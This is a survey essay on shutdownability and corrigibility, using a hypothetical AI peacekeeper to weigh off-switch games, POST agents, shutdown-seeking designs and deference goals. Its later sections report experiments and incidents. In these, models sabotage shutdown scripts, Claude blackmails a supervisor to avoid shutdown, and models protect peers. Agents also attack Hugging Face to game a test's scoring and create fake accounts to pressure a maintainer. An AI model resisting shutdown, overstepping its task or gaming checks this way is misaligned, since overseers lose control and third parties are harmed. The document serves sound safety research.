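Even an AI that starts out unsure about the right questions may later resolve its uncertainty. In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the AI has learned everything it can about what people want, it has no further reason to defer to them.

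In the earlier example, where the action has a 70 per cent chance of being good, the problem can arise before the AI has learned anything. If the human errs 20 per cent of the time, waiting for the human's decision is worth 7 − 13 × 0.2 = 4.4. If the AI could instead disable the switch, study people's behaviour and then judge the action correctly 95 per cent of the time, that would be worth 7 − 13 × 0.05 = 6.35. An AI that foresaw this would disable its switch now because of what it expected to learn later.

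A defender of the uncertainty approach can reply that an AI that has correctly learned what people want no longer needs much correction. If people value governing themselves, the AI should have learned that too, and should leave the decision to them. This is a good reply if the AI does learn what people want. But the problem is much more serious when combined with Carey's, because an AI with a mistaken model of human values would interpret all its evidence through that model. It could end up very confident in the wrong answer, and would then tolerate almost no disagreement from the people who could see the mistake.

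A superintelligent peacekeeper could read every public record and predict how each government would vote on shutdown, so it would probably soon learn little from the vote itself. It would defer to its founders most in the early years, before they had much need for it to do so.

### When the human knows less

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption. The human is still perfectly rational and the AI still shares the human's goal, but each sees only part of the situation.

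In one example, a human wants to delete some files and has either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. Only the human knows which. The AI has code that works properly on just one version, and only the AI knows whether it is legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the value of running the code in each case. Not running it has a value of 0.

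| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the human cannot tell which code the AI has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses, which is worth 0. On version 2.0, running the code is worth 2 on average, so the human agrees. The two versions are equally likely, so always asking is worth 1 on average.

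The human and the AI can do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and checks with the human only about modern code. The human then knows that any request concerns modern code, and agrees only on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the AI sometimes acts without consulting a perfectly rational human, even though the two have the same goal.

Garber and colleagues also prove that the AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the AI knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. An AI peacekeeper with better sensors than any government and an accurate model of what each government wants would come close to the second case. The governments could keep their legal right to approve its actions, but the AI would gain nothing from letting them use it.

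Giving people more information can make an AI defer to them less often. In a variant of the game with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks the human when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When the human sees the full number, the average result improves from 1 to 4/3, but the AI asks about only one of the two kinds of code. Better intelligence services might therefore help governments get better results from a peacekeeper without making it consult them more.

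If the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. But if it can send only a limited number of messages, allowing one more can change its best policy from always deferring to hardly ever deferring. A superintelligence would be closer to this second case, because it would have to compress what it knew into briefings officials could read before a decision. Garber and colleagues also consider people who ignore what the AI's decision to defer reveals. These people sometimes make worse decisions with more information, which could give the AI an incentive to keep them less informed.

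The results assume a single decision, a rational human and advice that carries no penalty, and Garber and colleagues do not know how often their examples would arise in practice. The AI's best policy maximises the payoff it shares with the human, so by that measure the human benefits when the AI acts without asking. But the payoff may leave out something people care about. States might accept a somewhat higher risk of war to keep the final decision for themselves, and an AI whose payoff counted only wars would treat their wish to be consulted as a drawback.

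## Later designs for agents that let themselves be stopped

The early designs keep an agent that maximises expected utility and adjust its rewards, learning rule or beliefs. More recent proposals change the agent's goals or preferences. Thornley would train agents to have no preference about when shutdown comes. Others would make shutdown itself the goal, or make accepting correction the agent's only or highest-ranked goal.

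### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a possible course of events for an agent, from start to shutdown. An agent with these preferences might prefer making ten paperclips to making five if shutdown comes on Friday in both cases. But it has no preference between a trajectory that ends on Friday and one that ends on Sunday, however many paperclips it makes in either.

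Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference between them if it chooses at random.

An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. If someone is indifferent between two $10 notes, adding a cent to one is enough to make them choose it. An agent that is indifferent about shutdown is just as sensitive, because a slight increase in the value of staying on gives it a reason to resist. Thornley calls a lack of preference that survives such small improvements a preferential gap, and gives the example of a customer who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream. The customer still chooses at random after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, despite always choosing mint with chips over plain mint.

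No single utility scale can represent these choices, because pistachio would have to equal both kinds of mint even though one kind is better than the other. The customer's preferences are therefore incomplete, which violates a condition of Thornley's Second Theorem. If the mint became bad enough, the customer would still choose pistachio every time. A POST agent's lack of preference between trajectories of different lengths has no such limit, so no improvement to a longer trajectory makes the agent prefer it to a shorter one.

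### Why the agent would not pay to delay shutdown

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between trajectory lengths need not resist shutdown half the time, because outside training agents choose between lotteries over trajectories. Complying might mean a 99 per cent chance of shutdown today and resisting a 1 per cent chance, but both leave some chance of shutdown on every possible date. A POST agent can prefer one such lottery to another.

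Thornley then assumes that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference among them, just as a customer who is happy to let a prize wheel choose the flavour won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. From this and some further assumptions about competence, Thornley proves that a POST agent never gives anything up to shift probability between trajectory lengths, a property called Neutrality.

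In Thornley's example, a misaligned agent cares only about paperclips, and resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip.

| | Chance that shutdown comes early | Paperclips if it comes early | Paperclips if it comes late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Allow shutdown** | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| **Resist shutdown** | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting shutdown with allowing it separately for each possible shutdown date. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip on both dates, so it allows shutdown.

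The argument holds only if resisting shutdown uses resources that the agent could otherwise put towards its goal. Thornley thinks it nearly always does, because resisting takes time, energy and computing power. One exception is an agent that builds its factory on top of the shutdown button because the site is convenient. Thornley proposes having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

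This exception might often apply to a peacekeeping AI. To do its job, the AI would hide its hardware from aggressors, keep backup copies and guard its communications. The same measures would make it hard for its founders to shut it down, without requiring the AI to give up anything more.

Another exception arises if the agent would take surviving as evidence of its own power. Suppose it expects that, if it resists and is still running in the later period, it will make ten paperclips then instead of two. Resisting is then better if shutdown comes late and worse if it comes early, and Neutrality does not settle the choice. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would make only a feeble effort. In the example, that effort raises its chance of surviving the first period from 10 per cent to 10.01 per cent. The reply is less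 reassuring about a superintelligence, because even a feeble effort might be enough for it to avoid shutdown.

### Usefulness and recklessness

With a few more assumptions, Thornley derives a rule for the choices that Neutrality leaves open. The agent adds up its expected utilities for each possible trajectory length, without weighting them by how likely each length is. Suppose it can make $1 for its user now, or invest and make $3 later if it is still running. Over the two lengths, early shutdown and continued running, taking the money now gives 1 + 1 = 2 and investing gives 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

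A neutral agent behaves roughly like a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any given moment. That person would still save money and avoid injury. The utility-indifferent agents described earlier act as if shutdown will never happen, so they neglect to prepare for it. A neutral agent takes shutdown into account but does not try to change when it happens.

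The same attitude makes the agent reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 legally or steal $2. The chance of shutdown is 99 per cent if it steals and 1 per cent if it works honestly. If it isn't shut down, it earns another $100. Honest work is therefore worth about $100 on average, and theft about $3. The neutral agent steals anyway, because theft leaves it $1 richer than honest work would, whether or not it is shut down.

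Thornley accepts this drawback because the owners can shut the agent down, train it to avoid crime and try again, so only POST has to be right the first time. That is a good reply for an agent that handles money, but a peacekeeper's reckless act might be a bombardment, which retraining could not undo. Fear of dismissal also restrains human officials, whereas a neutral peacekeeper would ignore the chance that governments would retire it for using excessive force.

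Neutral agents can also have a reason to arrange resistance in advance. Suppose an agent will earn an extra $3 if a coin lands tails and it is still running, but its owners will probably shut it down first. It could build a robot that resists shutdown only after tails. Late shutdown would then make it more likely that the coin had landed tails, so the agent's expected earnings in that case would rise from $2.50 to $3.33. Its expected earnings from early shutdown would stay at $2, so it would build the robot if it were cheap enough. Once the coin has landed, the agent no longer has a reason to pay for resistance. Thornley therefore considers the problem minor as long as agents need substantial resources to bind themselves in advance. A peacekeeper that commanded many other machines could do so with few resources.

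### Training with a discounted reward

Ordinary training rewards the best action each time, which teaches an agent to choose one length consistently. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, instead reduce the reward for lengths that the agent has already chosen often. The agent goes through the same small environment many times, collecting coins. In run number i, a coin of value c earns

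λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how many times the agent has already chosen the current length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect at that length. Dividing by m removes the advantage of longer runs, because the best result at any length counts as 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9 and each run can be long or short. If an agent has chosen long seven times and short three times in ten runs, its reward for the next run is multiplied by 0.9² = 0.81 if it chooses long and by 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23 if it chooses short. It would do best to even out its choices, but it cannot remember the earlier runs, so its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as it can in the time available. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for this reward does both.

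They tested the method in gridworlds, which are small maps of squares. In their main example, the agent has four moves, and stepping on a button gives it four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 on a short run and 3 on a long one. They measured usefulness as the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the run length it has chosen. They measured neutrality as the entropy of its choice of run length, which for two lengths is 0 if it always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. After 131,072 runs, the agents had learned to be both useful and neutral, without needing many more runs than agents trained with an ordinary reward. But each agent trained in a single gridworld, so the experiment could not show whether the behaviour would carry over to a new one.

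Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested this by training neural networks on 976 gridworlds with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and evaluating them on 200 new ones.

| | Usefulness in new gridworlds | Neutrality in new gridworlds |
|---|---|---|
| **PPO, ordinary reward** | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| **PPO, discounted reward** | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| **A2C, ordinary reward** | 0.635 | 0.000 |
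| **A2C, discounted reward** | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The discounted reward made the agents less useful in the training gridworlds but more useful in the new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from memorising their training. The neutrality scores show that this randomness carried over only partly to the new gridworlds, since an agent that chose one length 79 per cent of the time in every gridworld would score about the same.

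They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 multiple-choice descriptions of gridworlds. In 1,000 new ones, it chose the best long option 436 times and the best short option 564 times, and never chose a worse one. Another 100 prompts offered a higher expected reward for influencing a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight. A model trained with the ordinary reward did this 91 per cent of the time, and the model trained with the discounted reward did it 47 per cent of the time. A model that had only learned to pick between two options at random would score about the same as the latter.

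A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* addresses this doubt with two larger models and 500 prompts unlike those in training. In each prompt, the model can choose to make a later shutdown more likely. Doing so raises the expected score but lowers the score for each possible shutdown time, so a neutral agent should refuse.

| | Average probability of paying, before and after training | Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice, before and after |
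|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | 62% → 30% | 59% → 1% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 42% → 23% | 53% → 0% |

Both models ended well below 50 per cent, so they had learned more than to choose at random. Llama also learned a cruder rule than its trainers intended. It became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so had no downside or improved its score at every length.

How often a model would pay in practice depends on how it turns probabilities into actions. If it always takes its most likely option, it almost never pays. If it samples from its probabilities, a model that pays 23 per cent of the time has about a 73 per cent chance of paying at least once in five independent opportunities, and a peacekeeper would have far more than five.

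### Objections to POST agents

Thornley expects POST to be easier to train than full alignment, because it is a simple property and trainers can easily observe how long a trajectory lasts. Cullen and colleagues have not yet compared how well POST and other safety properties carry over to new situations. The models in their study chose between a few written options about imaginary tasks, which is very different from deciding whether to give up control of the world's weapons.

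Thorstad objects that usefulness is the wrong measure because it ignores the value of having more time. If a short run yields a coin worth 2 and a long run a coin worth 4, an agent that chooses evenly between them collects 3 on average, and one that always extends its run collects 4. If the later coin is worth 100, the averages are 51 and 100. Both agents get the maximum usefulness score. Thorstad calls the lost value a safety tax and points out that it can be arbitrarily large.

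Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Thornley's theory also implies that the agent would stop choosing lengths at random once it faced the uncertain choices of the real world. The tax would then be what the agent loses by never giving anything up to stay on and by acting recklessly. Nobody has yet measured this loss.

Incomplete preferences might also expose an agent to exploitation. Someone could lead it through a series of trades to pay for an option it could have had for free, and the agent might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley answers that the agent can make a plan at the start and keep to it.

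The proposal is weakest on successors. Copies of a neutral agent are neutral too, and an agent that wanted a different kind of successor would have to train one, which people might notice. But in a discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, one respondent accepts that POST alone guarantees nothing about successors. If building other agents helped at every possible trajectory length, a POST agent would build them, though it would not sacrifice anything to hide them. A peacekeeper that had to stay ahead of rival AIs could not rely on copies, so its founders would need to check each new version for neutrality.

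### Agents that want to be shut down

In *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose giving an AI the single final goal of being shut down. Developers would keep the means of shutdown out of its reach and offer to shut it down in exchange for useful work. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier, extreme version of the idea, in which an agent receives negative rewards everywhere except in a permanent shutdown state, where the reward is zero. The agent tries to shut down immediately, so it does no work.

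*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) turns the idea into a test for dangerous abilities. The AI's main goal is to shut itself down, and its secondary goal is to help people. It runs inside two nested sandboxes, enclosures that limit what software can reach. The inner one is deliberately weak, with a button just outside it that shuts the AI down. The outer one is as strong as its builders can make it.

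The builders design the inner sandbox so that an AI with any worrying ability can get out. For example, they could publish a website that shuts the AI down as soon as it visits. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the internet would then visit the site. To test for the ability to manipulate, they could shut the AI down when it solves puzzles about what other people believe, provided that solving them is easier than manipulating someone. A weak AI would fail to get out and turn to its secondary goal.

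This design does not require people to judge correctly that an AI has become dangerous, or to give up its benefits once they know. But Conitzer shows how much else it requires. For every dangerous level of ability, four assumptions must hold:

- A lower level of ability is enough to get out of the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI between those two levels before they build a stronger one.
- That AI leaves the inner sandbox and presses the button at once.
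- Developers then stop building stronger AIs.

If all four assumptions hold, nobody ever builds a dangerous AI. Conitzer calls them strong and doubts the last in particular. After a shutdown, developers could strengthen the inner sandbox slightly and restart the system. If they repeated this often enough, they would end up with a dangerous AI that could not reach its button. States in an arms race would have a strong incentive to do this, especially if each suspected the others of doing the same.

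An AI that wants to be shut down may also do harm to bring that about. Thornley and colleagues note that it could behave badly on purpose, and Conitzer mentions an AI that shuts itself down by blowing up the world. Suppose governments promise to shut down a peacekeeping AI after twenty years of good service. If shutdown loses 5 per cent of its value to the AI with each year of delay, a shutdown worth 100 today is worth about 36 in twenty years. Threatening to start a war might give the AI a 90 per cent chance of being shut down tomorrow, which is worth more, about 90.

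Governments could try to remove this incentive by vowing never to shut down an AI that made threats. The AI would have little reason to believe them, because they would want to shut down a dangerous AI. A defender could reply that giving in to the threat and shutting the AI down would end the danger, whereas an AI that wanted power would demand more. This is true if no harm occurs before the shutdown and people can manage without the AI.

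Conitzer worries about that second condition too. People might come to depend on an AI that fails for years to reach its button and then one day succeeds. To reduce this risk, Conitzer suggests exits that an AI either finds immediately or never finds. A peacekeeper faces a more basic difficulty. It would have to understand governments, break into hostile systems and act throughout the world, and the inner sandbox is meant to detect those abilities. If the sandbox worked, the peacekeeper would shut down soon after it started. The design is therefore better suited to warning developers that they are close to building such a system than to controlling one in operation.

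### Deference as the main goal

POST and the goal of being shut down are meant only to make an agent shutdownable. Some researchers aim instead for full corrigibility.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in a 2017 essay that corrigibility tends to improve itself. An agent with even a rough idea of what its overseer wants can tell that the overseer wants to know about the agent's mistakes and to stay in control. It therefore helps correct its remaining faults and builds successors that also serve the overseer. Christiano concluded that developers are aiming for a broad basin of attraction, within which a partly corrigible agent becomes more corrigible over time, rather than a narrow target.

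Suppose an agent starts with 100 faults, and each round of retraining introduces ten new ones. If the agent helps its developers find and fix 60 per cent of its faults each round, the number falls towards about 17. If they fix only 5 per cent, it rises towards 200. Whether the agent improves therefore depends on how willing it is to expose its faults, and some faults make it less willing. An agent that was mistaken about who its overseer was, or that regarded persuading the overseer as a form of help, might never report the error. The process also needs overseers who keep correcting the agent, and governments that had relied on a peacekeeper for twenty years might no longer be able to correct it.

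In his 2024 essay series *Corrigibility as Singular Target*, Max Harms proposes making corrigibility the agent's only goal. The agent would keep the peace because its principal, the person or group it answers to, had asked it to. Harms worries that any other final goal would compete with corrigibility. In an earlier example, the peacekeeping AI accepted shutdown because it gave 5 points to respecting its founders' instruction. If the stakes in keeping the peace were ten times as high, accepting would be worth 60 + 5 = 65 and blocking 80, so the AI would block the shutdown. An agent that cared only about corrigibility would have nothing to weigh against the instruction.

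Nobody yet knows how to train an agent to have exactly this goal, or how to check that it does. An agent with no other values would serve a cruel principal just as well as a kind one. This matters more for a peacekeeper than for an office assistant, because whoever became the peacekeeper's principal would command the strongest force in the world.

### Ranked objectives and their proofs

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) lets the agent have a task but ranks it last among five separate objectives: deferring to humans, keeping the off switch within their reach, telling the truth, limiting its impact on the world, and doing its task. Large gaps between the objectives' weights are meant to stop a lower-ranked objective from outweighing a higher-ranked one.

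Suppose each objective has a score between 0 and 1, with a weight of 1,000 on deference and 1 on the task. Perfect work can add only 1 point and a 1 per cent loss of deference subtracts 10, so the agent will not accept that loss. It would still accept a loss below 0.1 per cent in exchange for perfect work. If the task score had no upper limit, a large enough success would outweigh any fixed weight on deference, so Nayebi's design needs a bounded task reward.

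Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a version of the partially observable off-switch game. Another proof covers agents that act over many steps and create other agents. It allows for small errors in what the agent has learned and in how well it plans, and puts an upper limit on the chance of a violation. The proofs assume that the five scores measure the right things. If the score for truthfulness rewarded statements that merely sounded honest, the agent would put sounding honest ahead of its task.

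*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets similar requirements. Blocking a shutdown the human wants must always be a worse option for the AI than complying, and causing a shutdown the human does not want must always be worse than not causing it. Non-Archimedean utilities are values ranked so strictly that no amount of a lower one makes up for any loss of a higher one. This ranking rules out the small trades that finite weights allow, but it also means that a peacekeeping system that ranked its off switch strictly above peace would let a war begin to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk to the switch.

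Nayebi also proves that if an attacker can modify an agent in any way, no general method can decide whether the modified agent will ever violate corrigibility. The modified agent could, for example, behave perfectly until some program finishes running, and then disable its off switch. Anyone who could always tell whether such an agent would misbehave could also tell whether any given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that.

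The result does not rule out checking particular agents, especially those with a simple design. Nayebi shows that inspectors can certify behaviour over a fixed number of steps. A peacekeeper's founders could therefore ask for a certificate that covers a limited period and renew it before it expires. But each certificate would depend on an accurate model of the system and its surroundings, which inspectors would have to build for a mind far more capable than their own.

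### Whose instruction counts

These designs mostly assume one overseer, or several who agree. A peacekeeper would serve states that disagree, sometimes about whether it should exist.

A POST agent does not need to know who its legitimate principal is. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the arrival of a specific signal, so that a robot can still avoid being run over by a car. Whoever can send the signal can stop the agent. A neutral peacekeeper would not use resources to protect the signal from thieves, because it would be using them to change the date of its shutdown. An aggressor who stole the code that triggers the signal could switch the peacekeeper off on the eve of an invasion. Training the agent to value guarding the code for its own sake would give it a reason to treat a real vote to shut it down as a forgery. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found a related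 conflict in current models. When the models cannot verify who sent a request, they tend either to ignore genuine requests or to obey planted ones.

The founders could guard the signal themselves by splitting its code among five states so that any four could send it together. The AI would then not have to interpret the vote. But whoever physically held each part of the code would control it, and after a coup or civil war, that might not be the government the other states recognised.

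Nobody has to order a shutdown-seeking peacekeeper to stop, so states would not need to agree at the time. They would have to agree beforehand on which abilities should open the inner sandbox, and Conitzer leaves open who should decide this. An aggressor could also exploit the AI's goal by offering to help it reach its shutdown button, and the AI would accept help from the state it was supposed to restrain.

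Deference raises the problem most directly, because the agent has to work out what its principal wants, and a group may have no single preference. Suppose three states rank the options for a peacekeeper as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State A** | Keep it | Narrow its mandate | Retire it |
| **State B** | Narrow its mandate | Retire it | Keep it |
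| **State C** | Retire it | Keep it | Narrow its mandate |

States A and C would rather keep the peacekeeper as it is than narrow its mandate, A and B would rather narrow the mandate than retire the peacekeeper, and B and C would rather retire it than keep it as it is. Every option loses to another by two votes to one, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. If the states vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the third option always wins. A peacekeeper that chose the order of the votes could therefore choose the result while obeying the majority in every vote.

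Ranking deference first does not help, because the states disagree about what deference requires. Nayebi's basic model has a single human, so its proofs do not cover the case where one state orders the agent to stop and another orders it to continue. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, treats who may stop what as a legal question as well as an engineering one, and finds binding stopping requirements in only seven of forty AI governance instruments.

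The founders could also widen the group of principals beyond a few leaders. Clark calculates how large the group must be to deter the welfare-maximising AI described earlier from manipulating its overseers. Under simplifying assumptions, the overseers' share of the population must be at least as large as the share of its goal that the AI would recover by manipulating them. If manipulation recovered 1 per cent of the goal, about 80 million people would have to share the power to stop the AI. A group that large would be harder to capture than five heads of government, but it could hardly decide overnight, and its members' states would still have to agree on how to count the votes.

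## How current models behave when told to stop

The designs described so far rest on proofs and on experiments with small agents and models. Researchers have also tested how large commercial models, which companies train mainly to be helpful and follow instructions, respond when told to stop.

### The Palisade experiments

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published the best-known early tests in May 2025. It gave models maths problems and had them run a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the computer down. A model could comply by running the command anyway, leaving the remaining problems unsolved, or resist by first doing something to stop the shutdown, such as changing the script that carried it out. Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down* reported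 that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini sometimes sabotaged the mechanism even when told to allow the shutdown.

Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), covers thirteen models. According to Thorstad, the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time when they had no instruction to accept it. An instruction to comply reduced this to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction put shutdown ahead of every other instruction. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports instead that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent under stricter instructions. Palisade varied both the wording and the position of the instruction,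 which may explain the difference.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, also from 2025, offers a simpler explanation than a desire to survive: the models were told both to solve the problems and to accept shutdown, and could not tell which instruction took priority. The researchers rebuilt the environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each set of conditions. They counted the model as complying only if it fetched the next problem immediately. A model that looked through the files and then shut down therefore failed, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage.

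| Conditions | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately |
|---|---|
| **No advance instruction about shutdown** | 7% |
| **Instruction to comply if a shutdown message appears** | 84% |
| **Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else** | 100% |
| **The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it** | 100% |
| **Shutdown message arrives only after the maths is finished** | 100% |

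Under the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. Full compliance in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. The researchers accept that resistance could return in a modified environment. They regard the original behaviour as evidence that models can cause accidents by misreading instructions, but as weak evidence that models pursue their own aims.

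Palisade did not accept that ambiguity fully explained the resistance. Its follow-up found that clearer and more forceful wording reduces resistance but "often does not eliminate it", according to the researchers quoted in Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified wording in its own environment and confirmed that it worked less well than DeepMind's wording. The two groups therefore largely agree on the facts. Small changes in wording greatly affect whether these models stop, and nobody could have been sure beforehand which wording would be enough.

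In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, a critic argues that the models had recognised that shutdown would prevent them from finishing, but gave more weight to explicit instructions. On this view, developers can correct each case with a new instruction, but they cannot list every harmful action that a more capable model might find useful. One of the researchers replies that a model may resist shutdown to protect a task someone has just given it, or to preserve itself whatever its task. The researcher worries much more about self-preservation, because a user can stop a model from protecting its task by changing the instructions.

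That distinction is less reassuring for a peacekeeper than for an assistant. A peacekeeper would have one task for its whole existence, so protecting that task and protecting itself would usually require the same actions. The models in the last row of the table complied because they had nothing left to do, but a peacekeeper's task would never be finished, so any order to retire it would interrupt its work.

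Thorstad also discusses a 2025 experiment by Anthropic in which Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five o'clock. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

### What newer models do

More recent experiments have produced conflicting results about how much depends on the prompt. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes work by Google DeepMind in which models almost never schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goal, which the prompts businesses use hardly ever do. But a team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that models protected one another from shutdown without any such language. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model it had previously worked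 well with. States that hoped to control an AI peacekeeper by having another AI switch it off would have to rule out this kind of protection.

ShutdownMod, which Biyani and colleagues released in October 2026, tests how models respond to a request to stop during ordinary work. The researchers take a recording of an agent doing a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, cut it off at some point, and insert the request. The model under test receives this shortened record and responds as if it had done the earlier work itself. It can stop, postpone, refuse, or check a digital signature to see whether the request comes from its trusted operator. A model that ignores the request and issues another command for the task also counts as not complying.

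The method needs no specially written scenario, so researchers can keep making new tests from new recordings. Biyani and colleagues used 50 tasks from each of two software benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 recorded sessions with real developers. They tried six kinds of request at ten positions in each recording, which gave 9,000 tests for each of seven models. The requests ranged from a plain stop order to a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget.

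Overall, the models failed to comply with 0.8 per cent of requests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent in the developer sessions. The researchers also ran the two benchmarks without the signature check. In a further test, where the right response was to keep working, they hid false shutdown requests in files that the agents read.

| Model | Failed to stop on Terminal-Bench, with signature check | Failed to stop, without signature check | Obeyed a false request |
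|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 3.8 27B** | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| **Kimi K3** | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| **Grok 4.6** | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| **GPT-5.6-Sol** | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| **Fable 5** | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the signature check, Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of genuine requests to stop and nearly all the false ones. With it, the model complied with every genuine request on the same benchmark. This is encouraging for a peacekeeper, because its founders could also sign their orders. However, a signature proves only that someone used the right key, not that they still had authority to act for the state.

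In the developer sessions, about 61 per cent of the failures to comply came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models said they continued because the task was unfinished, and others said they had nearly finished. When told to stop because of its budget, Kimi K3 treated the order as a reason to hurry. On Terminal-Bench, the most common explanation was that the request looked suspicious, but few of the models that gave it had used the signature check. Biyani and colleagues caution that the models' own explanations do not establish what caused the behaviour.

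The same model could also behave very differently across settings. Qwen failed to stop 0.9 per cent of the time on SWE-bench and 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench, although both consist of software tasks. In the developer sessions, it failed on 18.2 per cent of plain orders to stop. The benchmarks use different interfaces and scoring rules, so the tasks may not explain all of these differences. But an average over many settings is a poor guide to how a model will behave in any one of them.

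ShutdownMod measures only what a model does after it receives a shutdown request. A model that persuaded its operator never to make one would get a perfect score. The researchers also blocked the commands that models issued, so no model had a real chance to defeat a shutdown. All the goals came from the prompt. A goal that a model had acquired in training might produce more resistance, and one of the Google DeepMind researchers expects that it would.

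### Agents that exceeded their authority

Two incidents in July 2026 concern a different part of control, whether agents stay within their assigned task. In the first, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

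Many of these agents had tasks that an error in the test had made impossible. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so they could trick the scoring system. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. The incident is evidence that agents can go beyond a narrow remit to do well at their assigned task, but it is not evidence that they resist shutdown, because no one had ordered them to stop.

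GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the most obedient models in ShutdownMod, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity in the attack. An unreleased OpenAI model accounted for most of the rest. A model that reliably stops when asked can therefore still exceed its authority until someone tells it to stop. Founders who relied on the stop order would also need to notice when the peacekeeper had crossed a limit.

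The incident also suggests that AI systems assigned to check one another might cooperate instead. These agents ran separately, but they found each other within hours, divided up the work and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to help the group. They had similar aims and most were copies of one model, so systems with different developers and opposed duties might cooperate less readily.

The second incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which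 the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt caused no harm.

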